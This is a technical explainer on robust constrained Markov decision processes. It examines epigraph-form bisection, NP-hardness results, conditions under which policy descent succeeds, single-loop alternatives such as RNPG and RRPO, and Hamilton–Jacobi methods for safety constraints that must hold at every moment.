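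The same failure can make a solvable problem look impossible. If the cost in the example becomes a constraint with a limit of 0.3 and the main cost is zero, "always a₁" satisfies the constraint with a return of 0.1. But an inner loop that starts at "always a₂" reports a violation of about 0.2 at every threshold, including the highest, so a user could conclude that no safe policy exists. The hardness result for feasibility implies that no efficient procedure can detect all such mistakes unless P = NP.

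3-SAT has the same asymmetry. A satisfying assignment is quick to check, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula. A policy with Δ ≤ 0 corresponds to the satisfying assignment.

Some lower bounds on J⋆ are still easy to compute. One comes from choosing any single model in the uncertainty set and solving its CMDP by linear programming. A policy that meets the limits under every model also meets them under this one, and its worst-case return is at least its return under this model. The optimum of the CMDP is therefore at most J⋆. If the CMDP has no feasible policy, neither does the robust problem, so a "no" is certain in that case.

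In the original three-state example, either model alone gives a lower bound of 0.1. Combined with the bisection's answer, this places J⋆ between 0.1 and 0.505, so the user can see that the search may have stopped too high. The bound can also be useless. In the two-model junction, a driver who knows which turn is clear has a return of 0, while the best stationary policy for the robust problem has a worst-case return of 2.37. In the first 3-SAT construction, each model on its own has an optimum of 0 whether or not the list is satisfiable, because a single clause can always be satisfied.

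## When can the inner problem still be solved?

The hardness results rule out a guarantee that covers every RCMDP, but in some special cases descent cannot get stuck. In the 2026 paper that disproved Theorem 4, Kitamura and colleagues partially replace the theorem by proving that either of two conditions is enough for subgradient dominance.

Both conditions concern ties, which occur when several pairs of a cost and a model attain the largest violation at a given policy. Each pair has its own action values Q(s,a), which are long-run costs.

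- **Shared model:** at every policy, all the tied pairs have the same model, although their costs may differ.
- **Robust action values:** at every policy, one tied pair has action values at least as high as those of every other tied pair, for every state and action.

The theorem also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. A policy with no tie satisfies both conditions, so only ties can create a trap.

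### Why costs may conflict but models may not

The proof has to show that a policy is optimal whenever some weighted average of its tied gradients predicts no drop.

If the tied pairs share a model, we can apply the same weights to their costs. Under one model, the average of several returns is the return of the averaged cost, so the averaged gradient is the gradient of the return in an ordinary MDP. Ordinary MDPs have no traps, so the policy minimizes the averaged return. Any other policy has an average at least as high, and its largest return is at least as high as its average, so no policy has a smaller largest violation.

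In the toll problem, for example, descent at a threshold of 2.5 settled near x = 0.406, where the main cost and the toll both exceed their limits by 0.136. With weights of 0.65 on the main cost and 0.35 on the toll, the two slopes cancel, so the weighted average of the violations is 0.136 for every x. No x can therefore bring both violations below 0.136.

When the models differ, the averaged return is not the return of any single MDP. A gradient multiplies the effect of an action by the number of times the current policy visits the state, and that number depends on the model. In the three-state example from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, this makes "always a₂" a trap, although "always a₁" is optimal. The table gives the effect of choosing a₁ on one visit to s₁ and returning to a₂ afterwards.

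| Model | Change in cost per visit | Discounted visits to s₁ under "always a₂" | Discounted visits to s₁ under "always a₁" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | −0.09 | 0.45 | 9.36 |
| P₂ | +0.81 | 9.05 | 0.54 |
| Total change, weighted by visits | | +7.29 | −0.405 |

The gradient at "always a₂" uses the visits under that policy, so the loss under P₂ far exceeds the gain under P₁. Under the optimal policy the proportions reverse, and the gain is larger than the loss. (In s₂ the figures are the same with the models exchanged.) If both rows came from one model, they would have the same number of visits, and changing the policy could not reverse the sign of the total.

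Robust action values make ties between models harmless in another way. The tied pairs have the same overall return, and none has higher action values than the robust pair, so the long-run cost from every state is the same under all of them. If switching to some action lowered the cost under the robust pair, it would lower it at least as much under every other tied pair. Every average of the gradients would then predict a drop, and descent would continue. So where descent stops, the policy is optimal under the robust pair. Any other policy does at least as badly under that pair, so its worst case is at least as bad.

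A state-action rectangular set with a single cost has robust action values because the opponent can choose the worst distribution for each action separately. The words "at least as high" matter in the condition. If a driver always takes the first turn, the second turn doesn't affect the return, so models that differ only at the second turn all tie. An earlier version of the paper required tied action values to be identical, which fails in this situation.

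The condition also covers a wider class, r-rectangular sets. In these, the next-state distribution after each action is a fixed-weight mixture of r shared distributions, and the opponent chooses each shared distribution independently.

Neither condition is necessary. In the two-model junction, when the policy chooses each turn with equal probability, the first turn has an action value of 1.92 under one model and 2.82 under the other, and the second turn has these values swapped. The models differ and neither gives higher values for both turns, but this policy is still the best stationary one, and descent finds it.

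### Which problems qualify

The table applies the conditions to the inner problem, which without constraints is the RMDP itself.

| Uncertainty | Constraints | Condition that holds | Status of the inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known model | Several | Shared model | Descent approaches the optimum |
| State-action rectangular set | None | Robust action values | Descent approaches the optimum, but dynamic programming already works |
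| Penalized opponent with a unique worst model | None | Both | Descent approaches the optimum of the penalized problem |
| Finite set without rectangular structure | None | Neither in general | Traps with two models, NP-hard with many |
| State-action rectangular set | Several | Neither in general | NP-hard |
| Penalized opponent | Several | Neither in general | No guarantee; NP-hard for small penalties (inferred below) |
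| State-rectangular set | None | Neither in general | Subgradient dominance is open; dynamic programming works for convex sets |

The guarantee applies mostly in settings where other methods exist. It covers none of the standard uncertainty sets in the table when a problem has both model uncertainty and several constraints, the combination EpiRC-PGS was designed for.

### One known model with constraints

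A cost-robust MDP has a known model and an uncertain cost. At a fixed threshold, the inner problem of a CMDP is a cost-robust MDP whose possible costs are the N + 1 adjusted costs cₙ − bₙ/H. A CMDP has only one model, so the shared-model condition holds at every policy.

The same reasoning covers convex MDPs, which minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure under one known model. In imitation learning, for example, the function can measure how far the agent's visits differ from an expert's. A convex function equals the maximum of its tangent planes at each point, and each plane is linear in the occupancy measure, so it equals the return of some cost. A convex MDP is therefore a cost-robust MDP with one possible cost for each plane. Two other groups had already proved subgradient dominance for convex MDPs in 2025. Kitamura and colleagues point out that subgradient dominance fails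 once the transitions are uncertain too, even with a state-action rectangular set, because the extended class includes the NP-hard RCMDPs.

For a CMDP, the inner loop can therefore get as close to Δ⋆ as required. We can infer from the 2026 theorem and the corrected bisection test that the whole double loop is sound for CMDPs, but the theorem itself concerns only descent.

Corollary 4.4 of the 2026 paper bounds the number of updates. After T updates with exact subgradients and a learning rate of 1/√T, the best policy visited is within C × T^(−1/4) of the optimum, where C depends on the problem but not on T. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many updates. Substituting the constants from the proof and dropping the smaller terms gives roughly

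T ≈ 256 S²A⁴ / (μ_min⁴ (1−γ)¹⁸ ε⁴)

for S states, A actions and a smallest starting probability of μ_min. At γ = 0.9, the factor (1−γ)⁻¹⁸ is 10¹⁸. For seven equally likely starting states, four actions and an error of 0.1, the bound comes to about 8 × 10³¹ updates.

Running that many updates is infeasible, but the bound is very pessimistic. In the 2024 experiments, Kitamura and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the CMDP, which makes the factor 10³⁶, but came close to the true optimum with 10,000 updates per threshold. The result is useful because it shows that the method doesn't get permanently stuck at a suboptimal policy, so extra updates with smaller steps eventually help.

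### What linear programming already does

Linear programming solves the same CMDPs exactly and needs no search over thresholds. Its variables are the occupancies d(s,a), and it solves:

minimize H Σ d(s,a)c₀(s,a), subject to H Σ d(s,a)cₙ(s,a) ≤ bₙ for n = 1, …, N

The occupancies must be nonnegative and consistent with the transitions. For every state s′, this means

Σ d(s′,a) = (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)d(s,a)

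where the left-hand sum is over actions and the right-hand sum is over states and actions. A problem with seven states, four actions and five constraints has only 28 variables, seven equations and five limits. Dividing each d(s,a) by the total for its state gives the optimal policy. If the model is available as a table of modest size, there is little reason to use bisection instead.

The epigraph method can still be useful when the problem is too large for such a table. The usual alternative is then a Lagrangian method, which typically has to average its past policies and so runs into the storage problem described earlier when those policies are large neural networks. The epigraph method returns a single policy, which is an advantage over Lagrangian methods but not over linear programming, which also returns one. However, the 2026 theorem does not cover neural networks, because it assumes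 a separate probability for every action in every state.

### Finite sets of models

Li proved that if a finite set satisfies the shared-model condition because ties between models never occur, then the same model is the worst for every policy, and the robust problem is an ordinary MDP. To see why, suppose one model is the worst for some policy and a different model is the worst for another. If the first policy changes gradually into the second, the worst model must change at some point, and at that point two models tie.

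Li also extended the number-splitting hardness result for two models to randomized policies. The extension adds a second choice for each number, with an extra cost that the policy can avoid under both models only if it doesn't randomize. The worst-case return then reaches half the total only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, so finding the exact best policy is still NP-hard.

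Li discusses a dynamic formulation that avoids the difficulty by letting the opponent choose a new model at every step. Dynamic programming then works for any convex and compact set of models. Because the opponent has more power, the resulting worst case can be too pessimistic, but it is a safe upper bound on the original one.

In the three-state trap, this approach finds the true optimum because "always a₁" has the same low return no matter how the opponent switches between P₁ and P₂. In problems without constraints, a policy found this way could also be a starting point for descent.

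### Penalizing the opponent

A penalty for moving away from a nominal model can make the worst model unique. The KL penalty in EpiRC-PGS's evaluator does this by giving a single worst distribution for each state and action. A large enough penalty on the squared distance from the nominal model does it too, and does not require a rectangular set. With a single cost, either penalty makes descent reliable.

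With several costs, the penalty gives each cost a unique worst model. This is weaker than the shared-model condition because the worst models can differ between costs. Suppose the driver's nominal model is p = 0.8. For the main cost, the penalized opponent makes a jam more likely after either turn. For the toll, the opponent leaves the model unchanged, because both roads lead back to the same junction and have the same future tolls. There are therefore two worst models when the main cost and the toll tie for the largest violation.

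Such ties are common, because the best policy at a threshold usually balances the main cost against some constraint. Descent therefore tends to move towards policies where the shared-model condition fails.

A unique worst model for each cost is not enough to make the inner problem tractable. In the rectangular 3-SAT construction, each clause's cost has its own fixed worst model, and the inner problem is still NP-hard.

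The problem remains NP-hard with a penalty if the penalty weight τ may be small enough, although Kitamura and colleagues do not make this argument. Suppose the nominal model chooses among M clauses with equal probability. Always choosing the same clause then incurs a penalty of τ ln M, so the penalty lowers each worst-case return by at most that amount. At γ = 0.9, the best achievable values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable lists of clauses differ by at least 0.37. With 1,000 clauses and τ = 0.02, the penalty is at most 0.14, which is too small to close that gap. The argument does not extend to the weight of 2 used in the 2024 experiments, where it is unclear whether descent is reliable.

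### State-rectangular sets

Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance holds for every state-rectangular set when there are no constraints. They prove it for one example that resembles the two-model junction, where both of their conditions fail.

Li sketches a possible proof for convex sets. It replaces the set with a slightly smaller one that has no flat edges, so that the worst model is unique, and then lets the difference shrink to zero. Nobody has completed the proof yet. It would matter mainly for methods that learn from samples, since dynamic programming already solves these problems when the set is convex and the model is available. With several constraints, the problem is NP-hard for state-rectangular sets, because they include the state-action rectangular sets for which it is already NP-hard.

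### Checking a single answer

The argument for a shared model applies to one policy at a time, so it can also be used to confirm an individual result when the condition fails elsewhere. If the inner loop stops at a policy where no first-order change lowers Δ, and all the tied pairs there share a model, then that policy is optimal for the threshold. If its violation is also positive, the "no" is correct. This use of the proof is an inference, and it requires care because descent usually oscillates around a tie without stopping exactly on it.

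The single-model lower bound from the previous section is a more direct check. The user takes the worst model at the final policy and solves a linear program for the lowest Δ that any policy can achieve under that model alone. If this value equals the violation the inner loop found, no better policy exists.

The check can fail to confirm a correct answer. At a threshold of 0.3, the main cost and the charging limit tie for the largest violation under the charging robot's best policy, but their worst models differ. The robot could achieve a negative violation under either model alone, so solving either linear program doesn't show that zero is the lowest violation it can guarantee.

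## Can the search over thresholds be avoided?

Several methods drop the search over thresholds and improve a single policy from start to finish. The papers proposing them criticize EpiRC-PGS because it must solve the inner problem again for every threshold, it needs many samples when only a simulator is available, and a single noisy test can send the search in the wrong direction. Bisection multiplies the work by K + 1, usually about ten, so dropping it reduces the work by at most that factor unless the problem that replaces it is easier than the inner problem.

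### What noise does to a test

Ganguly and colleagues state that binary search works only when the estimates are perfect. We can check this on the toll problem, where the driver knows that p = 0.8, H is 10 and J⋆ is 2.71. Suppose the algorithm estimates returns by averaging simulated runs. If the policy takes the first turn with probability 0.4, the toll return of one run has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the average of n runs has a standard deviation of 0.8/√n. For the table, we assume that the error in the estimated violation is normal with this standard deviation and that the inner loop finds the best policy each time.

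| Test | Threshold b₀ | True Δ⋆ | Chance of a wrong move with 100 runs | Runs needed to cut that chance to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.49 | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.136 | 4% | 130 |
| 3 | 3.75 | −0.68 | 0% | 6 |
| 4 | 3.125 | −0.27 | 0.04% | 34 |
| 5 | 2.813 | −0.067 | 20% | 550 |
| 6 | 2.656 | 0.035 | 33% | 2,100 |
| 7 | 2.734 | −0.016 | 42% | 9,400 |

If the second test gives the wrong result, the search accepts a threshold of 2.5 that no policy meets. The interval then excludes the optimum for the rest of the search, which ends near 2.5 with a policy that exceeds the toll limit slightly, by about 0.14. Wrong moves are likely only where the true violation is small compared with the noise, and there they cause little error. The exception is a problem in which Δ⋆ stays at zero above J⋆, which is why the corrected test needs its tolerance.

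So noise limits the accuracy of bisection but does not make it useless. Ganguly and colleagues support their claim only by citing Michael Horstein's 1963 paper on sending messages over a noisy channel. That paper is better known for introducing a bisection method that tolerates wrong answers. The method keeps a probability for every candidate value and splits the total probability in half.

Noise also adds a bias. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true value, so thresholds fail too often when several costs are nearly equal.

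Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so the last tests need many runs. But the inner loop needs estimates at every update. With 1,000 updates and 100 runs for each, it uses 100,000 runs, about ten times as many as the seventh test. Any method that improves a policy from samples needs these repeated estimates. An evaluation with error ε typically takes about ε⁻² samples, so a method that needs ε⁻⁴ updates needs about ε⁻⁶ samples. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure for EpiRC-PGS, apart from logarithmic factors, but the figure depends on the guarantee that Kitamura's group later withdrew.

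### A fixed scale in place of the threshold

Ganguly and colleagues replace the whole search with one problem:

minimize over π: max{ J₀(π)/λ, J₁(π) − b₁, …, J_N(π) − b_N }

The inner problem of the epigraph form has J₀(π) − b₀ where this one has J₀(π)/λ. The search has to find b₀, whereas the user chooses the scale λ once, in advance. (It is not a Lagrange multiplier, despite the symbol.)

If we again plot policies as points, with violation on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, bisection moves the top edge of a right-angled corner and leaves the side edge at the limit. In the new problem both edges move, with the top edge at cost λv and the side edge at violation v. We raise v from zero until the region inside the corner contains a policy. If λ is large, the side edge hardly moves.

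This picture gives a simple bound. The optimal policy breaks no limit, so its value in the new problem is J⋆/λ. The minimizer's value is no higher, which means that its main return is at most J⋆ and that it exceeds no limit by more than J⋆/λ. Ganguly and colleagues recommend λ = 2H/ε to keep violations below ε. In the toll problem, the exact minimizers are:

| λ | x | Main return | Excess over the toll limit |
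|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.473 | 2.45 | 0.489 |
| 50 | 0.390 | 2.68 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 0.383 | 2.70 | 0.014 |
| Epigraph form at b₀ = J⋆ | 0.380 | 2.71 | 0 |

An error in the value of the new problem can become an error λ times as large in the main return. At λ = 200, the policy that never takes the first turn has a value of 0.0189, while the best policy has 0.0135. These values differ by only about 0.005, but the former's main return is 3.79, about 1.09 worse than the best policy's. In the epigraph's inner problem at b₀ = J⋆, the same policy has a violation of 1.08, which makes it easy to distinguish from a good one.

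The algorithm, RNPG (robust natural policy gradient), repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the worst-case return for every cost.
2. Find the largest of J₀/λ and the N violations.
3. Take the action values Q(s,a) of that cost under its worst model, multiply each probability π(s,a) by exp(−αQ(s,a)), and rescale the probabilities in each state so that they sum to 1.

As in EpiRC-PGS, the output is the best policy visited. Apart from the formula in step 2, the main difference is the update in step 3, which multiplies probabilities and needs no projection.

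Ganguly and colleagues give two guarantees. If the optimal policy satisfies every limit by at least a known margin ξ, they claim that about ε⁻² updates find a policy within ε of J⋆ that violates no limit. For this result, they tighten each limit by ξ and set λ to 2H/ξ, or to 2H if ξ exceeds 1. Without such a margin, they set λ = 2H/ε and claim an ε-optimal policy after about ε⁻⁴ updates. This takes more updates because λ grows as ε shrinks, so the minimization must be accurate to ε/λ = ε²/(2H).

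The margin condition is stronger than the common assumption that *some* policy meets the limits with room to spare, because it requires the *optimal* policy to do so. The optimal policy in the toll problem fails this condition because its toll return is exactly 2.

The assumption nearly removes the constraints from the problem. If the optimal policy meets the limits with room to spare, every small enough change to it also meets them, so none lowers the main return. For a state-action rectangular set, the kind Ganguly and colleagues consider, every local minimum of a single worst-case return is a global minimum, as long as every state may be a starting state. The policy must then have the lowest main return of all policies, including those that break the limits. The ε⁻² guarantee therefore covers only problems in which the constraints do not raise the optimal cost.

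### Where the faster rate comes from

The multiplicative update explains the better rate, although Ganguly and colleagues present the absence of a search as the key to efficiency. In the simplest case, with one known model, the difference between a policy's return and the optimal policy's return is a sum over states of how much worse the current action choices are, weighted by how often the *optimal* policy visits each state. These weights stay the same throughout the run, even when the cost in step 2 changes between updates, so the error in the minimized value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates.

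The same argument works for the epigraph's inner problem at a fixed threshold. We can therefore combine bisection with the multiplicative update, and each run then needs less accuracy than the fixed-scale problem does. With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and exact evaluations, the fixed-scale problem has λ = 200, so its error may be at most 0.0005. Bisection with eight halvings allows an error of 0.03 in each of nine runs. If the number of updates grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, the bound on total updates is about 400 times lower for bisection, even though it solves nine problems instead of one.

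These are worst-case bounds, and results in practice may differ. They also apply only to CMDPs, which linear programming can already solve. But they show that solving a series of optimization problems does not necessarily take more computation than solving a single one, because the single problem can be much flatter.

### Switching between the cost and the limits

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* builds on CRPO, a 2021 method for constrained problems with one known model. CRPO lowers the return of a violated constraint if there is one, and otherwise lowers the main return. It can oscillate near a limit, and it does not track the best acceptable policy it has found.

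The new algorithm, RRPO, adds a threshold b₀ on the main return, as in the epigraph form, but it changes b₀ as it goes. In terms of costs, each round evaluates the worst-case returns and then does one of three things, with δ as a tolerance:

- If some constraint return exceeds its limit by more than δ, it takes a step to lower that return.
- If the constraints hold but the main return exceeds b₀ by more than δ, it takes a step to lower the main return.
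- If everything is within δ, it stores the policy as the current answer and sets b₀ to that policy's main return.

As written, the published procedure stalls in the third case because it changes the threshold but not the policy. With exact evaluations, the next round finds the same policy within the same limits and stores it again. To make progress, the algorithm would also have to lower the main return in that case, as CRPO does.

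The paper claims that after T rounds the main return is within a term proportional to 1/√T, plus a term proportional to c, of the optimum. The tolerance on the constraints has the same two parts. The constant c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest amount of probability that can move between next states when one model replaces another. It is 0.5 for the charging robot, whose attempts to dock succeed with probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Running more rounds shrinks the first term but not the second. An earlier version of the paper omitted the second term. Discussion during peer review revealed that the proof had bounded a quantity incorrectly when it was negative, and the authors corrected the theorem.

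The remaining error makes the guarantee weak, because a method that ignores the uncertainty achieves the same kind of bound. Suppose we solve the CMDP for one model in the set by linear programming. As explained earlier, the optimal return for that model is at most J⋆. Switching to another model in the set changes a policy's return by at most γcH², so the solution's worst-case return is at most J⋆ + γcH², and it exceeds each limit by at most γcH². With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, γcH² is 0.9. The paper acknowledges that an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs should have a bound with the same constant error.

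The experiments compare RRPO with CRPO, not with EpiRC-PGS. In one, an agent trains on a grid where every move succeeds and is tested on a slippery one. RRPO learned a longer route that stays clear of the obstacles, while CRPO learned the shortest route. This shows that planning for uncertainty can matter, but it doesn't help decide whether to use a search.

Ganguly and colleagues point out that their single-loop method approaches the other one, CRPO, as λ grows. Their method lowers a constraint return only when its violation exceeds J₀/λ. As λ grows, J₀/λ shrinks towards zero, so the method comes to act on any violation of the limit, as CRPO does. They can then no longer bound the main return, which matches the flatness at λ = 200 in the toll problem.

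### Average costs and penalties

Satheesh and colleagues extend the fixed-scale idea to problems without discounting, where a policy's return is its long-run average cost per step. At the junction with p = 0.8, for example, a driver who always takes the first turn has an average cost of 0.1, because every second step is on a road and a fifth of those roads are jammed. The problem keeps the form max{cost/λ, worst violation}, with average costs instead of discounted ones.

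The evaluation changes because, without discounting, a pass of dynamic programming no longer shrinks the error under the usual measures. Satheesh and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates action values and an actor updates the policy. Their critic relies on a special measure under which the error does shrink, which other researchers had found for robust problems without constraints. They claim the method needs about ε⁻⁴ samples if there is a known margin and ε⁻⁶ otherwise.

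Their comparison of methods lists RRPO at ε⁻⁶ samples, but the RRPO paper calculates ε⁻⁴ for one common type of uncertainty set, from ε⁻² rounds of ε⁻² samples each. The comparison also leaves out the error proportional to c. For both reasons, its figures are not a reliable ranking of the methods.

Arnob Ghosh's 2024 penalty method also needs no threshold, but it assumes an oracle that minimizes the penalized return, a task that includes the hardest part of the problem. If the main cost is zero, the minimum is zero exactly when some policy meets all the limits, so the oracle would have to decide whether such a policy exists, which is NP-hard.

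### Tests against EpiRC-PGS

The direct comparisons come from Ganguly and colleagues, who ran both their own method and EpiRC-PGS. They used four small tasks with KL uncertainty:

- In *river swim*, a swimmer moves between six islands, and both the reward and the danger are greatest downstream.
- *Garnet* is a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions.
- In *frozen lake*, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with randomly placed hazards.
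- In *garbage collection*, a robot works on a four-by-four city grid where 40 percent of the blocks are hazardous at any time.

The table gives their results for EpiRC-PGS at γ = 0.99, the discount factor they used for RNPG. Main returns are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

| Task | Constraint limit | Main return: EpiRC-PGS | Main return: RNPG | Constraint return: EpiRC-PGS | Constraint return: RNPG | Seconds: EpiRC-PGS | Seconds: RNPG |
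|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 42.5 | −121.2 | −102.1 | 48.1 | 42.2 | 229 | 49 |
| Garnet | −90 | −100.6 | −208.1 | −108.3 | −98.7 | 316 | 78 |
| Frozen lake | 52.5 | −60.3 | −109.2 | 57.7 | 39.2 | 561 | 160 |
| Garbage collection | 52.5 | −142.5 | −172.2 | 55.6 | 22.1 | 400 | 177 |

RNPG met the limit in all four tasks and had the better main return in three. In river swim EpiRC-PGS had the better main return but broke the limit. RNPG was between 2.3 and 4.7 times as fast. (The text of the paper mentions a speed-up of nearly eight in Garnet, but its timings support at most six, at γ = 0.995.)

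The search does not explain the difference in speed. Ganguly and colleagues gave every method 1,000 updates, which EpiRC-PGS split evenly across ten thresholds, so each of its updates must have taken longer. They also attribute its slower runs at higher discount factors to a longer search, but they fixed the number of thresholds at ten.

The small number of updates per threshold helps to explain the poor policies. In their own KL tests, Kitamura's group used 1,000 updates per threshold, ten times as many as in these tests, though each step was half as large. An inner loop that stops early, like one that gets stuck, can make the search reject thresholds that some policy meets. These tests support the narrower claim that 1,000 updates produce a better policy when used on one problem than when split across ten, at least with these settings.

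At γ = 0.99, a reward of at most 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100, so the reported returns of up to 121 in river swim, 109 in frozen lake and 172 in garbage collection must be on some other scale. The results also use a constraint limit of 52.5 for frozen lake and garbage collection, but the lists of settings give 55 and 60. With a limit of 60, EpiRC-PGS would have met the constraint in garbage collection.

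Ganguly and colleagues also tested neural-network versions on CartPole, a standard task where a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Their two versions scored about 495 with constraint returns of 178 and 198, within the limit of 200. A robust version of CRPO scored 488 but exceeded the limit at 213. EpiRC-PGS scored 115 after 24,029 seconds of training, more than three times as long as any other method. Its constraint return was only 54, but when the pole falls early, fewer steps add to the constraint return.

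Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that binary search does not scale to large state spaces. The cause could equally be a failure of the inner loop, since they did not report what happened at each threshold. None of the tests compares a policy with a known optimum, so the tests do not show that RNPG is near-optimal.

### Do the guarantees fit the hardness results?

The hardness results of Kitamura and colleagues apply to both single-loop methods and bisection. When the main cost is zero, the fixed-scale problem has a minimum of zero if the limits are achievable. If they are not, the minimum is at least 0.37 in the 3-SAT construction at γ = 0.9, so solving the fixed-scale problem accurately would also solve 3-SAT. A guarantee with ε⁻² or ε⁻⁴ updates must therefore exclude the hard cases through its assumptions, allow a large error, or be wrong.

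| Method | Claim | Main assumptions | Relation to the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | ε⁻² updates with a known margin, ε⁻⁴ without | Small changes in transition probabilities; one policy that is best from every state | Excludes the 3-SAT construction, but many ordinary problems too |
| *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* | ε⁻² rounds, plus an error proportional to c | Accurate evaluation; every policy visits every state; diameter c | Allows a large error in the hard cases |
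| Satheesh and colleagues | ε⁻⁴ samples with a margin, ε⁻⁶ without | Every policy can reach every state under every model, without fixed cycles | Unsettled |
| Ghosh | No efficient procedure | An oracle for the penalized problem | Assumes the hard part solved |

Using KL sets does not remove the hardness. Suppose that in the 3-SAT construction the first step of the nominal model leads to each of M clauses with equal probability, and that the KL set has radius ln M. The opponent can then choose any clause with certainty. All the other transitions have probability 1, and a KL set does not allow such transitions to change. The hard problem can therefore be written with KL sets.

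Ganguly and colleagues exclude it by assuming that γp(s′|s,a) ≤ βp₀(s′|s,a) for some β below 1, where p₀ is the nominal model and p is any other model in the set. This means no model can raise the probability of a transition by a factor of 1/γ or more. The 3-SAT construction violates this assumption because the opponent raises a probability from 1/M to 1. But the assumption is very strict, allowing increases of less than about 11 percent at γ = 0.9 and about 1 percent at γ = 0.99. Even the small KL set at the junction violates it, since it allows the chance of a jam to rise from 0.2 to about 0.3. Ganguly and colleagues say they did not enforce the assumption in their experiments.

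They also assume that one policy solves the fixed-scale problem from every starting state. This fails in the toll problem with λ = 50, where x = 0.39 is best for a driver who starts at the junction and x = 0.44 is best for one who starts on the jammed road. The second driver pays the first toll a step later, so the same limit allows more tolls. Since the assumption fails in such a simple problem with one known model, it is unlikely to hold in realistic problems.

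Even with these assumptions, the printed proof has a gap. One step requires that, from every state, the cost that is largest overall be at least as high under the current policy as under the best policy. The assumption only compares the largest cost from each state, which may be a different cost. With one known model, the argument about fixed weights replaces this step. With several models, the claimed rates remain unproved unless someone repairs the step.

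The RRPO guarantee is consistent with the hardness results because c is 1 in the 3-SAT construction, and the theorem then allows an error larger than the gap between solvable and unsolvable lists. The construction can also satisfy the assumption that every policy visits every state, if each state has a small probability of being the starting state.

For average costs, requiring that every policy can reach every state does not by itself make the problem easier. Any discounted problem becomes an average-cost problem, with average cost J/H, if the process restarts with probability 1−γ at each step. If the process can start in any state, these restarts also make every state reachable. However, Satheesh and colleagues consider particular uncertainty sets, such as R-contamination, that let the opponent send the process to any state. In the 3-SAT construction, the opponent can choose only among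 clauses, so the hardness proof does not carry over directly. It remains unclear whether their guarantee is compatible with that proof.

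## How does the epigraph form handle safety that must hold at every moment?

The constraints of an RCMDP limit expected totals, such as the driver's discounted tolls. Many safety requirements are stricter and must hold at every moment. An aircraft must never hit the ground, and flying high for the rest of the trip does not make up for one collision. Control researchers used the epigraph form for such limits before Kitamura and colleagues applied it to RCMDPs. With these limits, dynamic programming works again once the threshold is made part of the state.

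### Reaching a goal and staying there

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a goal region and an unsafe region. The controller must bring the system to the goal region and keep it there, meaning that the system's distance to the region tends to zero over time. The system must also never enter the unsafe region. They look for a policy that achieves this from as many starting states as possible.

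Staying at a goal is harder than reaching it. In one example, an object moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1, and the goal is position 1. Starting from rest at position 0, the object reaches the goal in 1.41 units of time under full acceleration, but it arrives at a speed of 1.41 and overshoots. A policy that minimizes the arrival time swings back and forth through the goal. The fastest way to stop there is to accelerate fully for the first half of the distance and brake fully for the second, which takes 2 units of time.

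To express safety as a number, let h(x) be positive if the state x is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The requirement is then

max over k ≥ 0 of h(x_k) ≤ 0

where x_k is the state at step k. A limit on the sum would be much weaker. If h takes the values −0.5, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.5, the sum is −1.2, although the third state is unsafe. The maximum is 0.3, so it detects the violation.

A CMDP can also forbid every violation if its constraint adds up only the positive values of h and the limit is zero. But the Lagrangian method lowers its multiplier λ only when the policy is below the limit, and a sum of positive values can't be below zero, so λ never falls. If some starting states make a violation unavoidable, λ grows without bound during training, and the main cost hardly affects the policy. The epigraph threshold, as So and Fan point out, is instead subtracted from the cost, so it doesn't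 change the size of any gradient.

### Origins in Hamilton–Jacobi equations

The approach comes from continuous-time optimal control, where the usual tool is the value function, which gives the lowest achievable cost from each state and time. It satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that corresponds to the one-step update in dynamic programming.

Safety constraints can make the value function discontinuous, because the value is infinite at any state from which no control keeps the system safe. Standard theory then needs an extra assumption, for example that at every point on the boundary of the safe region some control steers the system inwards.

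*A general Hamilton-Jacobi framework for non-linear state-constrained control problems* (Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, 2013) gives an example where this assumption fails. A boat with a top speed of 1 must reach an island in a canal using as little fuel as possible. The current in the middle of the canal has a speed of 2, so a boat just upstream of an obstacle there will hit it whatever the pilot does.

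They remove the need for the assumption by describing the epigraph of the value function, which is the set of pairs (x, z) where z is at least the lowest safe cost from x. For each pair they define an auxiliary value:

w(x, z) = min over controls of max{ total cost − z, largest value of h along the way }

With time omitted from the notation, the lowest safe cost from state x is the smallest z with w(x, z) ≤ 0. This is the epigraph form with one threshold for each starting state.

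When the boat starts slightly closer to the obstacle, the lowest safe cost can jump from a finite number to infinity, but the auxiliary value w changes gradually because the depth to which the boat must enter the obstacle grows gradually from zero. Altarovici and colleagues proved that w is continuous and is the only continuous solution (in a suitable generalized sense) of its own Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They also showed that the set where w ≤ 0 does not depend on which function h describes the safe region, so measuring violations in feet instead of metres does not change the lowest safe cost.

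The same paper extends the result to a second player who works against the controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Lee and Tomlin, 2021) treats further games of this type, including some in which the cost is the worst value reached over time. In its example, the controller regulates two connected ponds and the opponent is the rain. The controller must minimize the highest level one pond reaches while keeping both ponds within their limits in the worst possible rain. Lee and Tomlin call the use of the extra variable z the "augmented-z method".

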